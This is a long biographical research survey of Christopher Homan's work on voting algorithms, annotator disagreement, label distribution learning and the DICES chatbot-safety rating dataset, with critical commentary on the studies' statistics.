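# Christopher Homan's work on annotator disagreement and AI safety ratings

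## Education, early research and the move to human-labelled data

Christopher M. Homan is an associate professor of computer science at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State. He studies machine learning from human judgements, particularly what to do when the people making those judgements disagree. This matters to AI safety because developers test whether a chatbot is safe partly by asking people to read its conversations and mark the harmful ones. If a developer keeps only the most common answer for each conversation, a harm that only a minority of readers sees drops out of the data and doesn't count against the chatbot. Homan came to this problem after working on computational complexity theory (the study of how much computing a problem needs), social networks and public health, and he now works on it with researchers at Google.

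Programs that sort text usually learn from examples that people have already sorted. An *item* is one thing to be labelled, such as a post or a chatbot conversation. A *rater*, or annotator, reads the item and gives it a *label*, also called a rating, from a fixed list, such as "offensive" or "not offensive". Because any one rater can make a mistake, researchers often collect several labels per item and merge them. The usual method is to keep the *plurality label*, the answer that more raters gave than any other, and treat it as correct.

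Merging raters' labels makes sense if every item has one true label and raters sometimes misread it. If each rater answers a two-way question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time, and adding raters raises that figure. Merged labels are also convenient, since a standard classifier is trained towards one answer per item and a standard accuracy score counts matches with one answer.

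The reasoning fails when raters disagree because they hold different views. If six of ten raters call a post harmless and four call it offensive, its plurality label is "harmless", the same as for a post that all ten call harmless. Adding raters would not remove the disagreement, because the four in ten are not making a mistake that more votes could cancel. The two posts differ in their *label distribution*, the shares of a population of raters who would give each possible answer. Estimating this distribution requires *disaggregated data*, which keep every rater's answer, and ten answers give only a rough estimate.

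### Education and election theory

Homan comes from Jamestown, New York. His Children's Institute biography, *Christopher Homan, Ph.D*, lists an AB in mathematics from Cornell in 1992, a PhD in computer science from the University of Rochester in 2003, and internships at Compaq Research and Los Alamos National Laboratories. He has been on the institute's board since 2022. RIT's *Christopher Homan* also lists a master's degree from Rochester. His doctoral adviser was Lane A. Hemaspaandra, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Christopher M. Homan*. Some of his first papers, including *Low Ambiguity in Strong, Total, Associative, One-Way Functions* (2000), dealt with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and therefore important to cryptography.

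Homan's early work on elections is the closest to his later work on annotator disagreement, since both involve combining many people's answers into one. Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*, begin with an example in which the winner depends on the voting method. Scaled to nine voters, it has four who rank the candidates a>b>c, three who rank them c>b>a, and two who rank them b>c>a. Under plurality, a wins with four first places. Under instant-runoff voting, b drops out first, b's two ballots pass to c, and c wins. Yet b would beat a by five votes to four and c by six to three. A candidate who beats every rival head to head is a *Condorcet winner*, and here neither plurality nor instant-runoff voting elects that candidate. Dataset builders also use plurality to combine raters' answers, although raters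 usually pick one answer and do not rank them all.

Some elections have no Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who would beat every rival head to head. In 1876 the mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed electing the candidate who comes closest to being one. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between adjacent candidates on the ballots needed for that candidate to beat every rival, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

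For example, in an election with the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, A beats B on the first and third ballots but loses to C on the second and third. Swapping the neighbours C and A on the second ballot changes it to B>A>C. A then beats both B and C by two to one, so A's score is 1. Because the ballots are symmetrical, B and C also score 1, and the election is a three-way tie.

Three ballots are easy to score by hand, but large elections are much harder. A candidate must sometimes climb past a rival she already beats to reach one she does not, so nobody can tell from a single swap whether it belongs to the shortest route, and the number of routes grows very quickly with the size of the election. Other researchers, including Hemaspaandra, had already shown that no algorithm can find the winner of every Dodgson election in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the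 input's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Homan and Hemaspaandra's way round this is a greedy algorithm, one that takes only swaps with an immediate benefit. For a candidate c and each rival d it counts two things:

- the deficit D, the number of ballots that put d above c minus the number that put c above d;
- the number S of ballots on which d stands immediately above c.

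Swapping c with d on one of the S ballots reduces D by 2 and leaves c's standing against everyone else unchanged. So if D is zero or more, c needs D/2 swaps, rounded down, plus one, to beat d. If D is less than 2S for every rival, there are enough suitable ballots, and the swaps don't interfere with each other because only one candidate can be immediately above c on any ballot. In that case, the algorithm adds up the swaps and marks the score "definitely". Otherwise, it returns a guess marked "maybe". For A against C in the example, D is 1 and S is 2, so the algorithm returns one swap, marked "definitely".

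To find winners, the algorithm scores every candidate and compares. If all the scores are definite, so is the verdict, and a definite verdict is never wrong: the method cannot certify a loser as the winner. The remaining question is how often it has to fall back on "maybe". With m candidates and n voters, and every possible ballot equally likely, the probability that this happens for even one candidate is below

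2(m² − m)e^(−n/(8m²)).

For three candidates and 1,000 voters, the bound is about 1 in 90,000. For ten candidates, it is greater than 1 with 1,000 voters, and so guarantees nothing, but falls below 1 in 1,000 with 10,000 voters. The method therefore suits elections with far more voters than candidates. Real voters do not fill in their ballots at random, so the method may not succeed as often in real elections, but a "definitely" is just as reliable. McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko independently reached the same core insight, but their method gives no such guarantee for individual answers. The idea also applies beyond elections. In *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) proved that a broad class of problems has algorithms that can certify their own answers.

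### People as data

Homan next worked with social psychologists on a system that controlled which participants in an experiment could communicate with each other. *Rumor clustering, consensus, and polarization* (DiFonzo, Bourgeois and colleagues, including Homan, 2013) reports two experiments on 16-person networks, 27 in the first and 33 in the second. Participants discussed an ambiguous event, such as a professor turning up dead, and then chose one of four rumours to explain it. In cliquish networks, pockets of neighbours settled on the same rumour. In *Network Structure Moderates Intergroup Differentiation Of Stereotyped Rumors* (DiFonzo, Suls and colleagues, including Homan, 2014), the networks mixed Democrats with Republicans, deaf with hearing people, and women with men. Participants whose neighbours came mostly from their own side grew more inclined to believe rumours that favoured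 it, but only where the network was cliquish. Judgements that people form in this way violate the assumption of independence behind the mathematical case for majority voting.

A second line of work concerned people whom ordinary surveys miss. In *Respondent-Driven Sampling in Online Social Networks*, Homan, Silenzio and Sell (2013) studied a method for reaching hidden communities, whose members may be unwilling to identify themselves because of stigma. Researchers start with a few members, who recruit people they know, and each new recruit does the same. Well-connected people are easier to reach this way, so the sample over-represents them.

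*Social Structure and Depression in TrevorSpace* (Homan, Lu and colleagues, 2014) examined friendship and depression on a social network for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and questioning young people, run by the suicide-prevention charity The Trevor Project. The researchers surveyed users aged 18 to 24 who reported suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the past year, and located 185 of them in an anonymised map of the friendships among 21,306 users. They split the respondents at the median score on a standard nine-question depression screen. The less depressed half had a median of 78 friends on the site, compared with 55 for the more depressed half.

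To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the respondents' positions in the network 100,000 times. If depression were unrelated to network position, the probability of a gap at least as large would be 0.059 (the p-value). Two of the six network measures they compared had p-values below the customary threshold of 0.05: the number of friendship triangles, in which two of a person's friends are also friends with each other, and a measure of membership in a densely connected core. This evidence is only suggestive. The survey filled up in eight hours, its respondents were far better connected than a random sample of users would have been, and a single survey cannot show whether isolation contributes to depression or results from it.

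*Toward Macro-Insights for Suicide Prevention* (Homan, Johar and colleagues, 2014) reports disagreement between raters as a result in its own right. The researchers wanted to train a program to detect distress in tweets. They filtered about 2.5 million tweets sent in the New York City area down to 2,000 that were relatively likely to touch on suicide risk, then divided these at random into two sets of 1,000. A novice rated one set and a counselling psychologist rated the other, on a scale of happy, no distress, low distress and high distress. They saw each tweet with the three before it and the three after it. A second novice rated 250 of the tweets the first novice had rated.

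The two novices reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.5 on those 250 tweets. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The novices disagreed about whether 52 of the tweets showed any distress. Most of their disagreements were over whether a tweet showed no distress or low distress, where it is hard to say that either rater made an error. The psychologist found low distress more often than either novice.

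The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on different raters' labels and tested it on tweets held back from training. The F-measure combines the share of flagged tweets that the rater had marked as distressed with the share of distressed tweets that the classifier flagged.

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice | 0.58 |
| Novice | Expert | 0.37 |
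| Expert | Expert | 0.64 |
| Expert | Novice | 0.48 |
| Both | Both | 0.37 |

A program trained on one person's labels for distress did much worse when tested against another's. Pooling the two sets of labels doubled the training data but still gave one of the two lowest scores. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the study had one expert, one main novice and test sets of 100 or 200 tweets, but the pattern is what one would expect if the two raters were applying different standards. In 2014 Homan and his co-authors concluded that a project like this needs the expertise of clinicians. They also noted that observers' understandings of "distress" may differ drastically, which is nearer to the position of his later work.

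In the same year, Homan published with the computer scientists Walter Lasecki and Jeffrey Bigham on crowdsourcing, the practice of giving small tasks to many people online. One of their papers, *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014), is about the variety of answers to questions with no fixed list of replies. A plurality vote is of little use for such questions because two people seldom write the same thing. Homan also led RIT's *Social Media* project, which aimed to detect job-related tweets using crowdsourced feedback and local knowledge.

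### The Lab for Population Intelligence

According to his Children's Institute biography, Homan came to his present subject through a community-based participatory research group, to which he belonged for five years. In such research, the community under study takes part in the work. The biography says this led him to problems that have several right answers, with different parts of a population preferring different ones, such as machine translation, recognising offensive language and public health surveillance. His publications are consistent with this account, but they also show that he met such problems in several parts of his work, including the distress study.

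At RIT, Homan heads the Lab for Population Intelligence, which designs algorithms that learn from human populations and aims to build systems that represent diverse values and beliefs. One of its projects, Bayelemabaga, builds translation tools for Bambara, a language of Mali. The lab is developing crowdsourced ways to collect and clean data and to train and evaluate translation models, and it hopes to make the work a national project in Mali. An early result was a 2020 pilot study of human translations from French into Bambara, by the master's student Allahsera Auguste Tapo with Homan, Michael Leventhal, Sarah Luger and Marcos Zampieri. Translation suits the lab's focus because a sentence can have several good translations, and a model's score depends on which of them the evaluators accept.

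Homan also cofounded the PhD programme of RIT's Golisano College of Computing and Information Sciences, according to RIT's *Laboratory Directory*. Two of his doctoral students, Tong Liu and Tharindu Cyril Weerasooriya, became his main collaborators on what the lab calls diversity-preserving supervised learning, which means training a program on the whole spread of raters' answers.

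## Predicting how a population would label an item

Homan, Liu and Weerasooriya have worked on predicting how a whole population of raters would label an item when only a handful of people have labelled it. Suppose 60% of a population would call a post harmless and 40% would call it offensive. If ten people drawn at random label the post, the share who call it harmless will differ from 60% by at least 20 percentage points about a third of the time. An error that large would almost never occur with a hundred labels, but most public datasets have three to ten labels per item.

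The usual score, accuracy, is no help here. Suppose one program predicts a 90/10 split for the post and another predicts 55/45. Both pick "harmless", so both count as correct, although the first has lost most of the people who would object. Homan's group therefore also uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions. If p is the true share for a label and q the predicted share, then

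KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all the possible labels. The 90/10 prediction scores 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, and the 55/45 prediction scores about 0.005. A perfect prediction scores 0. There is no upper limit, and the penalty is heaviest when a program predicts that almost nobody will give an answer that many people do give.

In practice, researchers do not know the true split, so they compare predictions with the few answers they have. Even a perfect prediction of 60/40 would score about 0.05 on average against samples of ten raters.

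### Pooling labels from similar items

Training a program to predict distributions was not new. Geng (2014), in *Label Distribution Learning*, proposed it for cases where several labels describe an item to different degrees, as when a photograph is mostly sky with some water. Nobody has to disagree for such a distribution to exist. Liu, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Predict Population-Level Label Distributions*, a group that included Homan, applied the idea to disagreement. They treated the five to ten labels on each item as a small sample of a population's opinions, and enlarged the sample by borrowing labels from other items:

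1. For each item, work out the share of raters who chose each label.
2. Group items with similar shares, using a clustering algorithm.
3. Add up all the labels in a group, and give every item in it the resulting distribution.
4. Train a classifier to predict that distribution from the item's content.

Ten items with ten labels each thus become one sample of 100 labels. This works if raters can interpret items in only a few ways for a given question, so that items with similar answers are samples from the same distribution.

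The group's main test data were 2,000 tweets about work. Each tweet had ten raters, five from each of two crowdsourcing platforms, who answered three questions: whose point of view the tweet took, whether its subject had a job, and whether it mentioned an event such as getting hired or complaining about work. Liu also included the method in a doctoral dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning From Crowdsourcing and Social Media* (2020), which studied employment and suicide prevention, the latter being the subject of Homan's earlier research on distress in tweets.

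When items are sorted into a few groups, an item near the edge of one group may have more in common with a nearby item in another group than with most of its own. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Pooling for Population-Level Label Distribution Learning*, instead gave each item its own pool of all items whose label distributions were within a set KL divergence of that item's. They tested this on the job tweets and on two image sets, one of natural scenes and one of facial expressions. On the point-of-view question, a classifier's KL divergence fell from 1.09 without pooling to 0.02 with it, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 100%.

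Those scores greatly overstate how good the predictions are. The researchers compared the predictions with the pooled labels rather than the raters' original answers, and the median pool for that result held 967 of the 1,000 training tweets. Nearly every tweet therefore had nearly the same distribution, which is easy to predict. A second way of choosing the pool size, which compared the real labels with 1,000 artificial sets generated from the pools, still gave a median of 875. For the facial expressions, the median pool contained all 1,250 training images.

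Pooling can hide a real difference between items even when the pools are small. Suppose two posts each get six "harmless" labels and four "offensive" ones, but the population would split 75/25 on the first and 45/55 on the second. Pooling them gives an estimate of 60/40 for both, which is wrong for each post and gives the wrong majority label for the second. Collecting more labels on each post would reveal the difference, but adding more posts with 6–4 splits to the pool would not.

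In *Improving Label Quality by Joint Probabilistic Modeling of Items and Annotators*, Weerasooriya, Ororbia and Homan (2022) tried grouping raters as well as items, and gave each pairing of an item group with a rater group its own label distribution. This time they compared predictions with the raters' own answers. On the point-of-view question, the better version of their method scored 0.54, compared with 1.09 for no grouping and 0.46 for grouping items alone.

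### CrowdOpinion

Two posts can receive the same labels for unrelated reasons, and with only three labels per post this will often happen by chance. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, therefore pooled posts by their text as well as their labels. Their method, CrowdOpinion, uses each post's label shares and 384 numbers that a language model produces to represent the post's meaning. A weight, w, sets how much the labels and the text each count in finding similar posts, from 0 (labels only, as in Liu's work) to 1 (text only). The posts in a pool then share a label distribution, which a neural network learns to predict from the text.

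They used six datasets of 2,000 posts each. Three came from the job questions. The others were Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, posts that about three raters each had judged on whether the writer meant to offend, and Facebook posts with an average of 862 user reactions. On all six, the best form of pooling predicted the raters' answers better than the same network without pooling. Pooling by text as well as labels beat pooling by labels alone on only two datasets, by at most 0.011, and did worse on the other four.

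These averages hide large changes to individual posts. One Facebook post was about the search for a child who had been taken into the water, and 795 people had reacted with "sad". The network predicted a "sad" share of 91% when posts were pooled by labels alone, but when the pooling also used text, the prediction fell to 17% in one version and 13% in another. The post already had hundreds of labels, so borrowing from similarly worded posts was unnecessary and lost good information.

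Borrowing makes more sense where a post has very few labels. A single rater thought that a joke about the Ku Klux Klan was probably not meant to offend, while CrowdOpinion predicted that some people would think it was. Weerasooriya and colleagues agreed with the prediction, but they checked it only against their own reading of the joke. Asking 50 more people would have been a better test.

### DisCo

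Pooling ignores who gave each label. If a post happens to go to three strict raters, its labels will make it look more offensive than the population would find it. DisCo, short for "Distribution from Context", addresses this by learning from pairs of items and raters. The name, which Lora Aroyo of Google helped to coin, also alludes to the inclusiveness of early disco. Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, trained a neural network that takes an item's content and a rater's identification number and predicts three things:

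- the label that this rater gave this item;
- the distribution of labels that the item received from all its raters;
- the distribution of labels that the rater gave across all items.

For a new item, DisCo predicts how every rater in the training data would answer and averages the predictions. The offensive-intent dataset had 157 raters, so each new post gets 157 predictions. The average includes lenient raters regardless of who labelled the most similar posts.

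The researchers tested DisCo on seven sets of labels, including labels for images and film reviews. It had the lowest KL divergence on three, and pooling by labels had the lowest on the other four. DisCo picked the plurality label more accurately than the other methods on five of the seven.

The table below compares these scores with those of a simple baseline, a program that ignores the content and predicts the dataset's average distribution for every item. The baseline's score is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the items' own distributions. Weerasooriya and colleagues report both entropies. Lower scores are better.

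| Labels to predict | Same average for every item | No pooling | Pooling by labels | Pooling that uses text | DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tweets: point of view | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Job tweets: employment | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job tweets: events | 0.90 | 1.46 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Reddit emotions | 2.06 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Intent to offend | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

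On the job tweets, pooling does much better than the network without it, but that network does worse than the constant guess. Pooling only matches the guess or slightly beats it, so most of its apparent gain could come from pulling every prediction towards the average. DisCo's results on Reddit emotions and on intent to offend are much stronger evidence that a program can learn how answers vary from item to item. The emotion result needs some caution, because the DisCo paper also reports a score of 0.71 on that data for a version of pooling by labels, far better than anything in the CrowdOpinion paper.

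DisCo needs a record of which rater gave which label, and most published datasets don't include one. The "population" it predicts is only the raters it was trained on, so if they don't resemble the public, the average of their predicted answers won't either. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that, with demographic information, DisCo could estimate a group's answers by averaging over its members. They also suggest that moderation systems could send posts with nearly even predictions to several human moderators. In their tests, such posts were often jokes, while posts with one-sided predictions tended to be plainly racist or hateful.

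### Guessing what offends other people

A cheaper way to learn how a group would answer might be to ask other people to guess. After CrowdOpinion and DisCo, Weerasooriya, Homan and their co-authors asked raters whether a political comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political leanings. They call the second judgement *vicarious offense*. Neither the raters nor language models were good at predicting what others would find offensive. When the researchers ran existing offensive-speech classifiers on the same comments, the classifiers often gave conflicting labels.

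A developer therefore can't safely replace a group's own answers with other people's guesses about what that group would say. This is a reason to recruit raters from many backgrounds, as Homan and researchers at Google did for DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety.

### Disagreement or carelessness

An obvious objection to this work is that a method that preserves every answer also preserves those of raters who are tired, confused or clicking at random. Weerasooriya and colleagues concede that some raters are almost certainly unreliable and that DisCo ignores this. The classic alternative, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each rater's error rate together. It assumes that each item has one true label, so a rater who regularly and sincerely dissents looks unreliable.

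In the group's experiments, networks trained on Dawid and Skene's estimates usually did badly. On the job-event question, one picked the plurality label only 6% of the time. Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that the method overfits when there are so few labels. These results are a good reason not to use the method on such data, but they do not show that the dissenting raters were sincere. The tests score a program on how well it matches the answers people gave, and careless answers count as much as thoughtful ones. In their 2022 paper, Weerasooriya and colleagues say that treating all disagreement as noise and treating all of it as meaningful are both based on "extreme assumptions" that are never entirely true.

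Homan, Weerasooriya and others returned to the problem in 2025 with ARTICLE (Annotator Reliability Through In-Context Learning), which assesses raters by the consistency of each rater's own answers rather than by agreement with the majority. A language model receives some of a rater's labels as examples and predicts the rest. A rater who clicks at random should fail this test, but one who often disagrees with the majority can still pass if their answers follow a pattern.

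This is a better test of sincerity than agreement with the majority, but a rater who marks everything "not offensive" without reading it would pass, because their labels are perfectly consistent. It can also make a careful rater look unreliable if the language model cannot infer the standard they are applying.

### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements task

Homan's lab entered DisCo in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, which tests programs that predict varied human judgements. Entrants predicted the distribution of answers to each item in the first part and each rater's answer in the second. In the official results, reported by Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the lab placed joint tenth of 15 entries in the first part and tenth of 11 in the second, counting two simple baselines in each. A baseline that always gave the most frequent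 answer ranked higher in both. Skipping one of the four datasets somewhat hurt the lab's results, because the organisers gave it the score of random guessing there, but its predicted distributions also had larger errors than that baseline's on the three datasets it entered.

The ranked entry was close to the original DisCo. After the deadline, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, including Homan, Weerasooriya and Deepak Pandita, revised it, as described in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (2025). The new version replaced the raters' identification numbers with short descriptions of each rater, with details such as age, nationality and education, which a language model turned into lists of numbers. The team also used newer language models to represent the text and, on one dataset, trained DisCo directly on the competition's own error measures. The table gives the errors in predicting distributions, with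 the overall winner, Opt-ICL, for comparison.

| Dataset | DisCo as entered | Revised DisCo | Most frequent answer | Opt-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| Irony | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrases | 3.71 | 2.21 | 3.23 | 1.20 |

The revision beat the baseline on all three datasets but did not beat the winner, Opt-ICL, on any of them. Opt-ICL gave a large language model examples of each rater's earlier answers. These examples helped a great deal, while demographic details barely helped. The competition still gives some support to DisCo's approach. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the three best systems all predicted individual raters' answers first and then combined them into a distribution, as DisCo does for a new item.

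Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore can't show how well any of these systems would predict the labels of people who weren't in the training data, who make up almost all of a population.

### A bet on human labels

Although Homan studies human labels, he and Mike Schaekermann publicly bet that research would rely less on human-labelled data by 2025. Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh of Google bet against them. The bet, on the question "Will Machine Learning Outgrow Human Labeling?", appeared in *The AI Bookie*, a column in *AI Magazine* (Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, 2020). Kurt Bollacker and Chris Welty were the other two authors.

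Homan and Schaekermann argued that sensors would replace some human judgements and that demand would grow for systems that do things people cannot. They also argued that many technically minded researchers dislike the messy work of collecting labels. They expected, without recommending it, that researchers would avoid human labels because disagreement makes test results less reliable, even where the substitutes represented human judgement less well. Aroyo and Paritosh replied that missing the nuance in raters' disagreement was a central weakness of AI systems, and that fixing it would take more human labels. Homan's own research supports their view of disagreement.

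The bettors agreed to use a random sample of 60 papers a year from each of three conferences: AAAI, NeurIPS and The Web Conference. One bettor from each side would check whether each paper used human-labelled data to train or evaluate a model. Homan's side would win if the share of such papers was significantly lower in 2025 than in 2020, on a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 180 papers in each year and a starting share of about half, the share would have to fall by roughly nine percentage points. Otherwise, Aroyo and Paritosh would win. The online version of the column by Schaekermann and colleagues still had no outcome listed in August 2026.

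## Measuring who finds a chatbot conversation unsafe

Homan and Lora Aroyo took opposite sides in the 2020 bet on human labels, but by 2023 they were publishing together on why raters disagree. According to Google Research's page *Lora Aroyo*, she was a professor at VU University Amsterdam and pioneered CrowdTruth as a visiting researcher at IBM. CrowdTruth is a crowdsourcing method in which each rating depends on the rater, the item and the question together. She now leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on data for evaluating AI. Their 2023 papers list Homan under Google Research, and one gives him a Google email address, but his RIT profile doesn't mention a post at Google.

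In these papers, "safety" refers to the content of a chatbot's replies. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) deals with text that could endanger users or communities, spread misinformation or violate the norms of respectful communication. People judge what meets that description by reading conversations and answering questions about them. DICES does not measure whether an AI system might deceive its developers or escape their control.

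### The DICES dataset

DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples of conversations from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply and saw the earlier turns as context.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
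| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in India and the US | 123, in the US |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Conversations per rater | A subset | All 350 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

The smaller set is better for comparing groups, because every rater judged every conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. The 104 raters who remained were fairly balanced by ethnicity, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. But 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest of the three age groups.

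DICES has dozens of ratings per conversation instead of the usual handful, which later made it useful for testing how many raters an evaluation needs.

Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of content policy. Any "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Without a "yes", any "unsure" made it "unsure". The policy questions covered the promotion of brands and celebrities, so a rater's verdict could be "unsafe" because a conversation promoted a product or because it incited hatred. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

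Under this rule, small error rates have a large effect. Suppose a rater has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, independently. The chance of at least one wrong "yes" is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. With the 24 questions in DICES-990, it is 38%. The rule also magnifies differences between groups. If raters in another group have a 3% chance of error per question, they will call 39% of harmless conversations unsafe after 16 questions, compared with 28% for the first group. Real errors probably cluster in certain raters and conversations, which would lower these figures. Researchers still can't tell from the overall verdict whether two groups differ a lot on one question or slightly on many, but they can check the separate answers, which DICES includes.

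The raters as a whole were more lenient than Google's own specialists, despite accidental "yes" answers. In DICES-350, the raters' majority verdict differed from the specialists' in 34% of conversations. The specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

### The "lynching tree" conversation

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot cheerfully approves and promises to be there when the person returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. The plurality label is therefore "unsafe", but ratings differed widely by race. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so a panel of only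 the White raters would not have produced a majority for "unsafe".

The researchers suggest that Black raters are more sensitive to the subject because of generations of racial violence. This is plausible, but nobody asked the raters for their reasons. The percentages also come from only 16 Black raters and nine White ones. If the two groups judged this conversation alike, a gap this large would occur about one time in 40, and with 350 conversations to choose from, several would show one by chance. Finding out whether the groups differ in general requires analyzing all the conversations.

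### The multilevel model

For that purpose Homan and colleagues combined the two sets, giving 1,340 conversations and, by their count, 252 raters and 101,286 overall verdicts. They collected the data in three phases, the first two on the 990 conversations and the third on the other 350. An ordinary regression would treat every verdict as independent evidence, but 350 verdicts from one strict woman are not 350 separate signs that women are strict. The researchers therefore used a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation an adjustment of its own:

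score = effects of the rater's traits + rater's adjustment + conversation's adjustment + noise

They coded "safe" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. The model converts a score to a 0 if it is below the lower of two thresholds, a 1 if it is between them and a 2 if it is above the higher one. Scores are in units of the noise's standard deviation. The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each effect. If the model is right, a 95% *credible interval* has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

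In the simpler versions, being a woman shifts the score by the same amount in every ethnic group. In the *intersectional* versions, the effects of gender, age and education can differ between ethnic groups. The term comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can face discrimination that neither membership alone explains.

Homan and colleagues write that they chose among seven models, although their results list eight. Three used all the data, and five used only conversations that experts had graded for severity. On all the data, the predictive score (higher is better) was −56,412 for the model without demographic traits, −47,374 with traits and −47,349 with interactions between traits. The gain from adding traits may be misleading. Forty-four raters did not report their ethnicity, and regression software usually drops such cases. Because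 the score is a sum over verdicts, dropping them would raise it even if the model predicted no better. Adding interactions raised the score only slightly, and the researchers say that models with and without them predict about equally well. They preferred the models with interactions, which they call intersectional, for their detail.

The table gives the main effects. Positive numbers mean more "unsafe" verdicts, and "extra" means in addition to the effect among White raters. The last three rows come from the model that uses the experts' severity grades.

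| Effect | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older age group, White raters | −0.43 | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| Being a woman, White raters | 0.24 | −0.16 to 0.63 |
| Being a woman, extra for East Asian raters | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
| Being a woman, extra for South Asian raters | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 |
| More severe conversation, White raters | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| More severe conversation, extra for Indigenous raters | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
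| High school education or less, extra for Indigenous raters | 1.14 | −0.23 to 2.75 |

The evidence is strongest for age and severity. Younger raters marked more conversations unsafe, as the paper's estimate, graph and discussion all show, although one passage states the effect backwards. The lynching-tree conversation was an exception, with 67% of the oldest group and 55% of the youngest calling it unsafe.

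The paper describes the results for both East Asian and South Asian women as strong, but the interval for the South Asian effect includes zero. So does the interval for the effect of education among Indigenous raters, which the paper calls "striking". There were only ten Indigenous raters, too few to give a reliable estimate when split by education. The evidence for how they respond to severity is somewhat better. In the model, their chance of marking a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rises by only 11 percentage points. But ten people cannot represent all the populations in the Indigenous category, which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

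Homan and colleagues' simpler model estimates an effect of about 1.12 for South Asian raters relative to White raters, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.48. This suggests that ethnicity matters on its own, although they conclude that it matters only in combination with other factors. The corresponding number in their intersectional model is small because it applies only to college-educated men in the first phase.

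The model also has no term for the rater's country, although the first two phases used raters in India and the United States and the third used only Americans. South Asian raters marked many more conversations unsafe in the third phase, and the paper links this increase to that phase's more harmful conversations. Part of the increase could instead come from differences between raters in India and raters in the United States.

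Demographic traits also leave much of the disagreement unexplained. Raters with the same recorded traits still differed by a standard deviation of about 0.8, more than the gap between men and women in either Asian group. Aroyo and colleagues say they use demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A rater's ethnicity may be associated with having experienced racism, but it does not show whether that particular rater has experienced it.

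Removing unreliable raters could also have affected the results. Homan and colleagues first flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They then inspected each suspicious pattern by hand and excluded 31 raters. The manual check was a sensible safeguard, but using disagreement as a warning sign can penalize people who sincerely disagree, as Dawid and Skene's method can.

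### GRASP

A group can be stricter than average without its members agreeing on which conversations are unsafe. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, measured agreement itself. Their group association index is

GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else.

A value above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers used a shuffling test like the one in the TrevorSpace study, but here they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and left the ratings in place.

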